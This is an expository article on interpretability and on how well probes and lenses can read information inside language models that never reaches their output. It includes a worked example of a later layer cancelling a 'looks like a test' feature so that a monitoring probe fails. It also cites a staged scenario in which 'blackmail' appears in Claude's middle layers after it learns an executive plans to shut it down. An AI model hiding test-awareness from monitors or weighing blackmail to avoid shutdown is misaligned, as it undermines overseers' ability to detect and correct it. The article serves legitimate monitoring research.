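# Information present inside a language model but absent from its output, and the limits of monitoring with probes

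## Layers, probes and what it means for information to be gone

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, computes many things that it never writes down. For example, a model given the text "(2 + 3) * 4 =" prints only 20, but the sum in the brackets, 5, often appears inside the network as it computes the answer. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) found such intermediate results partway through a small open model, LLaMA 3.2-3B, for about 64% of the expressions it answered correctly.

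A missing 5 matters little, but it matters more when a model leaves out that the answer is false or that the request looks like a test. Researchers in AI safety therefore want to read a model's internal state directly, often with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a label from the numbers inside the network. How well this can work depends on what happens to information between the middle layers and the final ones. People often say the information is "gone" by the final layers, which can mean at least four different things.

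### From tokens to a prediction

Most language models are decoder-only transformers. They split their input into tokens (words, fragments of words, digits, punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary, which may hold from 50,000 to more than 250,000 entries, and look up a vector for each token. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. This description of the residual stream comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), and much later work on the inside of language models relies on it.

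Each layer adds to the residual stream twice. Its attention block moves information between positions: an attention head compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mix of what it finds there. The vector at the "=" sign holds nothing about 2, 3 or 4 until attention brings it over. The layer's MLP, a small feed-forward network, then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result. The residual vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is therefore a plain sum, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, break down component by component:

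$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a_i^{k} + m_i^{k}\right)$$

Here $x_i^0$ is the vector for the token itself, $a_i^k$ is what the attention block of layer $k$ adds, and $m_i^k$ is what its MLP adds. After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the vector, which mostly means dividing it by a measure of its overall size. It then multiplies by the unembedding $W_U$, the final matrix that turns the last residual vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token:

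$$z_i = \mathrm{Norm}(x_i^{L})\,W_U$$

The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, the model picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the end of the text.

In these formulas, each layer only adds to the vector, so whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum unless a later component writes its negative. This does happen and is called erasure. An early contribution can also fade without erasure, because the normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector and later layers may add much larger terms.

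A token's logit is the inner product of the normalised final vector with that token's column in $W_U$. So the final vector may carry a trace of 5 along a direction almost perpendicular to the column for the token "5", and the trace then barely affects that token's logit.

Information at one position can also affect the output without reaching the last layer there. An attention head in layer $l$ reads the vectors that earlier positions held after layer $l-1$, so a result that doesn't persist past the middle layers at the "=" sign can still influence what the model writes ten tokens later.

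### Reading a layer from outside

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples, say true and false statements, records the residual vector at one layer, and fits a linear classifier to the records:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wx + b)$$

Training determines $W$ and $b$, and $g$ is usually the softmax. With two classes, the probe is equivalent to one direction in the residual stream and a threshold along it. Two metrics describe how well such a detector works. AUROC is the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags at a given threshold.

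*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, explains that probes can mislead in both directions. A low score may mean that the information is missing, or that it is in a form no linear classifier can read. A high score may come from something that only correlates with the label, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A nonlinear probe can read more, but it may compute the property itself from other information in the vector. The usual check is a control task, in which researchers train the same probe on random labels and count only the accuracy above what it reaches there. Even with this check, a probe can find only properties that someone thought to label.

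The logit lens needs neither labels nor training. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate layer, to see which token the model favours there:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x^{l}) = \mathrm{Norm}(x^{l})\,W_U$$

This treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing, and it is how Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues arrived at their 64%. But middle layers need not store information in the format the unembedding expects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed how badly this mismatch can distort the reading. In the open models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often returned the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it systematically favoured some tokens, so that its average distribution over the vocabulary was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own in most layers. The average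 distributions of the smallest and largest Pythia models tested (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differ by only 0.0068 bits. A concept that doesn't show up in the logit lens may well still be present in a different format.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, puts a learned translator in front of the unembedding, with a separate matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(x^{l}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l x^{l} + b_l)$$

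Training adjusts the translator so that the reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Belrose and colleagues consider this a safeguard, because training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model hasn't learned. But it is a serious drawback for finding information absent from the output, because a lens trained to predict the output will tend to miss everything else.

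Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, saw this when they compared lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, displacing Mars. The cruder logit lens showed Mars, but only in later layers. Their own tool, the Jacobian lens, replaces the translator with the average derivative of the final residual vector with respect to the intermediate one. It picks out words that the intermediate vector tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text, and it recovered unwritten steps more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets of prompts. It still ranks single tokens, so it can miss a concept whose name takes several.

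### Four senses of "gone"

Suppose one of these tools finds 5 in a middle layer and the model prints 20. In what sense is the 5 gone at the output?

1. It is not expressed. The text does not contain it.
2. The unembedding does not favour it. The logit for "5" at the last layer is not among the highest.
3. It is not linearly decodable at the last layer. A linear probe on the final residual vector does no better than guessing.
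4. No reader could recover it. No function of the final residual vector, however complicated, would do better than guessing.

The claims generally get stronger and harder to establish further down the list. Anyone can check the text, and anyone with access to the model can check the logits. Testing linear decodability requires a trained probe and adequate controls. No number of failed probes can prove that every possible reader would fail to recover the information, so that claim needs a mathematical argument.

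Most disputes on the subject come from confusing these senses. When a model answers wrongly but a probe finds the right answer inside it, the last step has not necessarily removed that information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a simple example. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the final residual vector equal $Z$, and let the logits for answers 0 and 1 be 0 and $Z-2$, respectively. The logit for answer 1 is then either −2 or −1, which is always below the logit for answer 0, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the final vector recovers the correct answer in every one of those errors. But the logits also determine $Z$ exactly, because the logit for answer 1 is −2 when $Z=0$ and −1 when $Z=1$.

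Real errors look at least partly like this. The same authors gave Pythia-1.4B, an open model with public training checkpoints, a list of six names with a task for each, then some distracting tokens, then a question about one name. At the end of training, a probe picked the right task in 225 of the 272 trials the model got wrong. In 78 of those 225, the model gave the right task a probability of at least one in six, which is what each task would get if all six were equally likely.

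A separate comparison used two decoders, one fitted to the final residual vector and the other to the logits of the candidate tasks. They did about equally well on the fully trained model's errors, so the comparison showed no loss of information between the last layer and the logits. But the test was weak, because each decoder had only 20 training examples per class and got less than a fifth of the errors right.

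They also found that, by the end of training, the probe at the best layer beat the probe at the final layer by 0.317 in accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha are right not to call this a disappearance, because the information is harder to read with a linear probe at the final layer, and other methods might not have that difficulty.

### Decodable, used, expressed

The four senses all concern the end of the network, while a second set of distinctions applies at any layer. Information is decodable if a specified method, such as a linear probe, can recover it from an activation (the vector at that point in the network). It can be decodable without the model believing it or any later computation depending on it. Information is used if intervening on it changes what the model does, and expressed if it is visible in the text or action the model produces.

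A probe score is evidence only of decodability. To test for use, researchers have to change the activation and watch the output. One way is to subtract from the residual vector whatever lies along the probe's direction $w$:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

Another is activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run.

Such tests can show that a model does not rely on the information a probe reads. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny models on strings of nested brackets, where the task is to close whichever bracket opened most recently. A probe could read nesting depth from the residual stream, and on the harder versions of the task its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy. Blocking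 attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one point.

These models have two layers and one attention head, so the result is better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens. It is also less clear-cut than it looks, because intervening inside the attention computation itself showed that the depth and distance directions do help direct attention. A finding of "not used" always means that the particular intervention detected no use. Barez and colleagues add that a second copy of the information elsewhere in the model can sustain the behaviour after the first is removed.

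Whether the model uses a piece of information also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish and found the word "Spanish" in the Jacobian lens about equally often whether they asked it to name the language or to continue the passage. When they replaced the internal vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude said the language was French and, asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A probe for "Spanish" would have fired on all of these tasks.

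Truth probes are an awkward case for safety work. *Decodability is Not Causality (2026)* splits a true/false probe into smaller features and switches them off in groups. The features that aligned best with the probe's direction were often not the ones that drove the model's answers. Selecting features by their activity as well as their alignment flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as selecting by alignment alone.

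### Why a monitor would read the middle layers

A safety monitor checks a model for signs of deception or unsafe intent. It usually has access only to the model's text, but a model may consider a harmful plan, or adjust its behaviour to a test, without writing about it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the plain-language companion to the work of Gurnee and colleagues, gives this as the reason for looking inside the model.

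The middle layers are of particular interest because the layers at either end mainly represent the current token or the next one. At the first layer, the residual stream holds little beyond the identity of the current token. In the last few layers, it shifts to representing the token the model is about to output. In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruit while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "orange" over a range of layers and then, in the final ones, "edly", the rest of the word. The researchers place the band with lasting, abstract content between roughly 38% and 92% of the network's depth, but acknowledge that the lower edge may partly reflect their lens's failure to detect such content in early layers.

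A probe in that band works only if the information is decodable there. It doesn't matter whether the model goes on to express the information or what state the last layer is in. The probe's alarms are therefore hard to interpret. In a staged scenario that Anthropic describes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As it reads the emails, the word "blackmail" appears in its middle layers. A monitor tuned to that word would raise an alarm, even though this model never threatens blackmail in the unmodified scenario.

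## What information theory says about loss inside a transformer

Under fairly standard assumptions, the final vector at the last position provably determines the whole prompt, and therefore everything the model computed from the prompt. This largely rules out the strongest sense of "gone", in which no reader could recover the information from that vector. A linear probe on the same vector may still do barely better than guessing.

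### The data processing inequality

Claude Shannon's information theory measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. If $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is what remains of it after seeing $A$, the mutual information of the two is

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Computation cannot increase this quantity. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state this rule, the data processing inequality, for any function $t$:

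$$I(t(A);Y) \le I(A;Y)$$

A transformer layer with fixed weights is one such function. Let $S$ be the input text, $X^l$ the residual vectors at all positions after layer $l$, and $Y$ any property of the text. The model computes each $X^l$ from $X^{l-1}$ and nothing else, so

$$I(S;Y) \ge I(X^1;Y) \ge \dots \ge I(X^L;Y)$$

The full set of states at one layer therefore cannot contain more information about the input than the full set at the layer before. For example, in prompts of the form "(2 + 3) * 4 =" with random digits, the text determines $Y$, the sum in the brackets. All the information about $Y$, in Shannon's sense, is therefore present before the first layer, and the model adds none by doing the addition.

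The data processing inequality does not apply to a single position taken alone. At the "=" sign, mutual information with the sum rises when attention brings the digits over, and it may fall again in a later layer while earlier positions keep their information. A rise and fall measured at one position therefore neither violates the inequality nor shows that the model as a whole lost information.

A large loss of information is certain only when the model picks a token. Llama-3.1-8B uses a final vector of 4,096 numbers to choose from about 128,000 tokens, and each choice conveys at most 17 bits.

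### The injectivity theorem

The inequality allows information to be lost between layers but doesn't show that any is lost. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts give different vectors. This holds even though several parts of a transformer look as if they should lose information, such as attention, which averages many vectors into one, and normalisation, which largely discards a vector's overall size.

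Their theorem concerns a model with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and real-analytic components, which are functions that equal a convergent power series around every point. The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training consists of any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final-layer vector at the last position, for prompt $s$ and trained weights $\theta$. Then, with probability one, all prompts up to the maximum length satisfy

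$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

The proof starts with two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the weights. This function is analytic because it is built from analytic functions, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. It isn't zero everywhere, because some setting of the weights always separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, the layers can add nothing, which leaves the two embeddings different. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can put nearly all its attention on the first position where they differ and copy that difference to the last position.

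Random initial weights then have probability zero of falling in the zero-volume set. Since there are finitely many prompts, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the probability is still zero when all pairs are considered together.

The probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of training steps. A gradient-descent step maps the weights $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. This map is analytic too, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that it can stretch and bend a region of weights but cannot squeeze a region with positive volume into a set of zero volume.

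*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extended the argument to every layer. The vector at any position depends only on the text up to that point, so the same reasoning applies to each position and its own prefix. The prefix may become harder to read from the vector between one layer and the next, but in this idealised setting the vector always determines it exactly.

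It follows that $I(r(S);Y) = I(S;Y)$ for any property $Y$ of the prompt, so the single final vector holds as much information about $Y as the text itself. But mutual information does not distinguish what a model has worked out from what merely follows from the text. The vector contains the bracket sum because an ideal reader could recover the prompt and then add 2 and 3, or run the model again and look in the middle layers. Likewise, if a prompt contains a 600-digit product of two primes, the final vector contains the primes, although the model never computed them.

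### Collision tests and prompt recovery

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-position vectors in about 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. Much of that increase probably occurs because the vectors get longer, since von Strauss found that separation relative to length stays roughly constant with depth.

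A harder test appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors, then compared all the results, more than 343 billion pairs per model. It also found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B.

In the most relevant test for hidden information, Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token is "dog" every time, but the final vectors in Llama-3.1-8B were all at least 6.2 apart. The passage therefore affected the vector that produces the prediction without changing the predicted word.

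Their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, reconstructs a prompt from the vectors at every position of one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces that vector. Once the first token is known, the second vector depends only on the second token, and the algorithm continues this way to the end of the prompt. It needs at most one pass through the vocabulary per token, and it uses gradients to try good candidates early. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates in random order took more than an hour.

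### Where the guarantee weakens

The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round. If the two closest vectors are a distance $m$ apart, moving every vector by less than $m/2$ keeps them all distinct, while a larger disturbance can merge two of them. Von Strauss proved this, then tested how coarsely real activations can be rounded before they collide, using prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. There were no collisions in bf16, the 16-bit format in which many models run, or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. With 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding method was crude. It used one step size per layer, set by the layer's largest value, so a few outliers made the rounding coarse for all the other values. Rounding the weights instead seems safer, since Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions even with 4-bit weights.

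The guarantee cannot hold for all prompts on real hardware. At 16 bits per number, the final vector of Llama-3.1-8B can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. There are more possible prompts than that once prompts are longer than about 3,860 tokens, so some of them must share a vector. Ordinary text makes up a tiny fraction of all token sequences and may not include such a pair.

Repetitive text is a more realistic cause of information loss. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that the effect of position fades with distance. Past some length, the difference is smaller than the rounding error, and the model can no longer respond to the two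 sequences differently. This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, which guarantees that the distance is above zero but sets no minimum. For ordinary text in GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance levelled off as the text got longer and did not shrink.

In a related experiment, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5, then Google's leading model, a long string of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. It began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. Its answers improved considerably when the prompt included a hint to check carefully, which suggests that rounding was not the only cause.

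The proof of injectivity also relies on assumptions about architecture and training that don't always hold. It requires analytic functions, which excludes ReLU, an activation function with a sharp corner at zero. Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 modern models and found that all of them use analytic activations. But two of those models, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, and this selection step is not analytic. Von Strauss adds that the proof does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both common in practice. Injectivity in the models people use is therefore well supported by tests but not proven.

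### Reading a single vector

A monitor at the final layer may have only one vector, and nobody has an efficient exact method for recovering the input text from it. Nikolaou and colleagues leave this case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies gradient-based recovery from GPT-2, also starts from the vectors at every position.

Trained decoders can recover part of a text from a single internal vector. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) used a trained adapter to feed the last token's vector into a second language model, which then reconstructed the text. It recovered about half the tokens of 16-token Wikipedia passages. For vectors from layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a word-overlap score that runs from 0 to 1 fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones, though the reconstructions preserved the general topic much better.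 Recovery was best around layers 10 to 15 of 32 and weaker in later layers.

In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained a decoder to recover input tokens from the last-layer vectors of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The decoder got 35% of the tokens right for 16-token inputs and 5% for 512-token inputs. In a separate test on small transformers, also with 512 tokens, it scored 5.0% on a trained model and 4.7% on an untrained one. Badger concludes that such vectors hold "relatively little input information", while Nikolaou and colleagues call them lossless. Both can be right, because Badger measures what a decoder can learn to extract with about a day of computing on one modern chip, while the theorem sets no limits on the decoder.

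### Usable information

Xu and colleagues provide a measure that takes the reader into account. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers, each of which turns an observation into a probability distribution over the possible values of $Y$. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise of the best reader in the family:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid A) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[A](Y)\right]$$

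Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the improvement over the best guess without any observation:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid A)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, $\mathcal{V}$-information equals mutual information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt et al., 2021) explains that a linear probe estimates $\mathcal{V}$-information when $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear classifiers.

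The data processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt it, so it has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does. A reader with limited computation can learn almost nothing from it, so decryption greatly increases the usable information, and encryption reduces it again. Neither operation changes the mutual information, because both are one-to-one.

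A transformer's layers can also make information easier or harder for a probe to read. Early layers may combine digits scattered over several positions into a sum that a linear probe can read, and later layers may transform that sum so that the probe can no longer read it. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens on Llama models and found more usable information about the answer in intermediate layers than in the final one. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (Kim, Lamb and colleagues, 2024) also found that usable information both rose and fell with depth.

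When a probe recovers less information from later layers, the decline may affect only part of that information. In RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, ordinary probes showed information about parts of speech declining in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues then gave the probe the original word embedding alongside each layer's vector, and subtracted what the embedding could predict alone. The remaining information about parts of speech, which depends on context, persisted into much deeper layers, so the decline came from information that the word alone already provided.

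### A cancelled feature against background noise

A small calculation shows how a probe can fail on a map that loses nothing. Suppose a middle layer marks requests that look like a test by shifting the residual vector along one axis. The reading along that axis is

$$u = \Delta\,Y + n$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, $\Delta = 2$ is the shift, and $n$ is whatever else the vector carries in that direction, such as features whose own directions are not quite perpendicular to it. Let $n$ be Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$. A detector that thresholds $u$ has

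$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Here that gives $\Phi(2.83) \approx 0.998$, so the detector is almost perfect.

Now a later component reads the feature from an earlier position and, whenever the feature is present, writes −1.9 along the same axis. This cancels 95% of the shift, leaving $\Delta = 0.1$, and does not change $n$. The AUROC drops to $\Phi(0.14) \approx 0.56$. If half the prompts have the feature, the usable information about it for a linear reader of this axis falls from about 0.91 bits to about 0.007, out of a possible 1. Amplifying the signal does not help, because multiplying by 20 restores the shift to 2 but also raises the standard deviation to 10.

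The map from prompts to vectors can still be one-to-one after the cancellation. For example, a prompt with the feature and $n = -0.04$ has a reading of 1.96 before the cancellation and 0.06 after it, while a prompt without the feature and $n = 0.05$ has a reading of 0.05 both times. Two such prompts have the same reading after the cancellation only if their values of $n$ differ by exactly 0.1, and even then their vectors differ unless they match on every other axis. Someone with a table of the exact vector for every prompt could still look up which prompts have the feature. A threshold on this axis cannot separate them, because readings with and without the feature are now mixed together.

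More realistic readers fall between a threshold and a lookup table. If the other axes reveal $n$, even a linear probe on the whole vector can estimate and subtract it, which makes the remaining 0.1 readable again. The figure of 0.56 applies only if the rest of the vector can't be used to estimate $n$.

Rounding can remove most of what is left on this axis. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.5 apart. If the axis were a single coordinate with a constant offset of 100, the remaining shift of 0.1 would change the stored number for only about one prompt in five. The other coordinates would probably still identify the prompt, and therefore whether the feature is present.

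### Which senses of "gone" survive

In the theorem's setting, information about the prompt is never lost in the fourth sense, that no reader could recover it. Real models can lose information in this sense when prompts are extremely long or repetitive or when the rounding is coarse, but the searches at normal precision have found no collisions. The theorem does not rule out loss in the other three senses. A model can leave a fact out of its text, give the corresponding token a low logit and store the fact in a form that a linear probe cannot read, all without losing any information.

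Nikolaou and colleagues write that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". That is mostly right, but it doesn't help much with monitoring, because a monitor has to use a particular reader that is practical to run. A more powerful reader is also not always better evidence about the model. If it can reconstruct the prompt, it could determine from the prompt whether the request looks like a test, even if the model has not done so.

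## Interference in associative memories as a reason to overwrite

In the example of the cancelled feature, a later component wrote −1.9 along the feature's axis. Training might produce such a component because of interference, which is noise in reading one stored item caused by other items whose vectors are not exactly orthogonal to it. If an intermediate result is no longer needed but still adds noise when other items are read, a model that cancels it should predict better.

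There is an exact theory of interference in associative memories, which store pairs in a matrix. It is much less certain whether interference also explains what happens in the residual stream.

### Reading one pair out of a sum

An associative memory returns a value when given its key. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, give the example of a person for whom Paris brings the Eiffel Tower to mind. The simplest version multiplies each value $v_j$ by its key $k_j$ as an outer product, which is a matrix, and adds up the matrices for all $m$ pairs:

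$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j k_j^{\top}$$

Multiplying this matrix by one of the keys gives

$$W k_i = v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j\,(k_j \cdot k_i)$$

If every key has length 1, the first term equals the stored value $v_i$. The second term is the interference, which is zero when the keys are orthogonal. But at most $d$ vectors can be mutually orthogonal in $d$ dimensions, so a memory with more than $d$ pairs must have overlapping keys.

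Random keys overlap only a little. If $a$ and $b$ are random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that $a$ points along the first one, and $a \cdot b$ is then the first coordinate of $b$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $b$ sum to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages $1/d$, and the typical size of $a \cdot b$ is $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 4096$, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

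The interference term adds $m-1$ values, each scaled by an overlap of this size. The overlaps have random signs, so on average the squared lengths add up, and the total has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{d}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}$$

With $d = 4096$, storing 100 pairs produces noise of about 0.16 against a signal of 1, and storing 1,000 pairs produces about 0.49. The noise becomes as large as the signal at about 4,096 pairs. Zhong and colleagues derive the same result in squared form, with a noise-to-signal ratio of about $m/d$ for $m$ pairs.

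The formula also applies to a plain sum of vectors. Suppose a residual vector is the sum of $m$ random unit vectors, one for each feature present, and a reader takes the inner product with one of them. The reading is 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{m/d}$. If the reader classifies the feature as present whenever the reading exceeds 0.5, it is wrong less than 0.1% of the time with 100 features and about 16% of the time with 1,000.

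### How many pairs fit

The capacity of such a memory depends heavily on what counts as successful retrieval. The memory returns something close to the stored vector only if the number of pairs is well below $d$. A language model's task is easier, because the right token only has to get the highest score. The score of candidate token $j$ for key $i$ is $u_j^{\top} W k_i$, where $u_j$ is the candidate's output vector. With $n$ stored pairs, the interference vector has length $\sqrt{n/d}$, but only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of that length lies along any one candidate's output vector. The noise in a score is therefore about $\sqrt{n}/d$, or less than 0.01 for 1,000 pairs.

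In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that the number of facts a memory can hold grows in proportion to its number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors. A $d \times d$ matrix, with $d^2$ parameters, can hold nearly that many facts. Their theorem counts retrieval as successful if, for every stored input, the correct output outscores all the others. They proved similar results for a two-layer MLP and for a one-layer transformer that must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and then name the right answer. Their lower bounds show that no other design could do much better. In experiments testing the theory, they counted a trained memory as successful at 99% accuracy.

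*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact capacity limit for a matrix with random Gaussian keys and targets. If $d^2$ is more than $2n \log n$, some matrix almost certainly ranks each of the $n$ targets first for its key, and if it is less, almost certainly no matrix does. The logarithm appears because the correct target must outscore every wrong candidate. Each wrong candidate's score is noise of size $\sqrt{n}/d$, and the largest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ times that. Setting this maximum equal to the correct score of 1 gives the threshold.

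Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found the same threshold using a simplified model in which each input has its own set of competitors. They also explain how the best matrix outperforms the plain sum of outer products. In the plain sum, the correct scores vary widely and some fall below their strongest competitor's score, while the best matrix raises each correct score just above it.

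Barnfield and colleagues also analyse a weaker goal, in which the target only has to rank near the top. They point out that this is enough when later layers refine the result. The table applies the formulas to $d = 4096$. Its figures are rough because the formulas are exact only as $d$ grows without limit.

| What counts as success | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|
| The returned vector is closer to signal than to noise | 4,100 |
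| Every target ranks first, using the plain sum of outer products | 170,000 (proven sufficient) |
| Every target ranks first, using the best possible matrix | 630,000 |
| Almost every target is in the top 1% of candidates | 2.1 million |

The last figure sounds better than it is, since the top 1% of 2.1 million candidates is still 21,000 of them.

### Transformer weights as memories

*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) explains why a trained transformer might contain memories of this kind. If the input and output embeddings are fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix between them is a weighted sum of outer products of those embeddings. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds key-value pairs to the matrix. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer transformer on sequences of characters and found that its matrices came to behave like the predicted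 memories.

The input to a real weight matrix is usually a residual vector, which is a sum of many contributions rather than a single key. Matrix multiplication is linear, so the matrix responds to each contribution separately and returns the sum of the responses. Leftover content in the input could therefore add interference. Suppose a matrix holds 100 pairs with $d = 4096$, and its input consists of the right key plus three leftover unit vectors that match no stored key. Each of the four vectors produces noise of about 0.16, and together they produce about 0.31. If a leftover vector does match a stored key, the matrix also returns that key's value at full strength.

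This kind of interference also affects the weights of real language models. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning models on invented facts. After learning that a fictional city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places were named with random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42", the models forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. The damage therefore depended on overlap, not just on the number of facts, as the term $k_j \cdot k_i$ would suggest.

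### From stored weights to the residual stream

All the capacity theorems above concern pairs stored in a fixed matrix. None of them implies that a layer should remove a vector from the residual stream once later layers have used it. That claim needs a separate argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The residual stream has few dimensions compared with what the layers write to it.
2. Content that later layers no longer need acts as noise when they read other content.
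3. The unembedding is also a reader, so leftover content disturbs the final scores too.
4. Training rewards only the final prediction, so the model gains nothing by preserving used content for its own sake.
5. Components that cancel or outweigh used content therefore reduce the loss, and training will tend to produce them.

Models are thought to represent more features than they have dimensions by using nearly orthogonal directions, which is called superposition. This works only if few features are active at once. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a vector must be for a layer of threshold units to compute the logical AND of every pair of features without error. The required width grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. For a million features and a width of 4,096, the paper's formulas allow only a few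 dozen to be active at once. Computing every pair is an extreme demand, but the result supports the idea that models benefit from overwriting features they have already used, because removing them would leave room for others.

Whether a network has to reuse space depends on how much it has. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes how to program transformers by hand so that each layer writes to its own coordinates and nothing needs to be cleared. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) studies transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and so must reuse the same coordinates. It proves that a layer can clear a stored unit vector by reading it and writing its negative, but this doesn't show that trained models do so.

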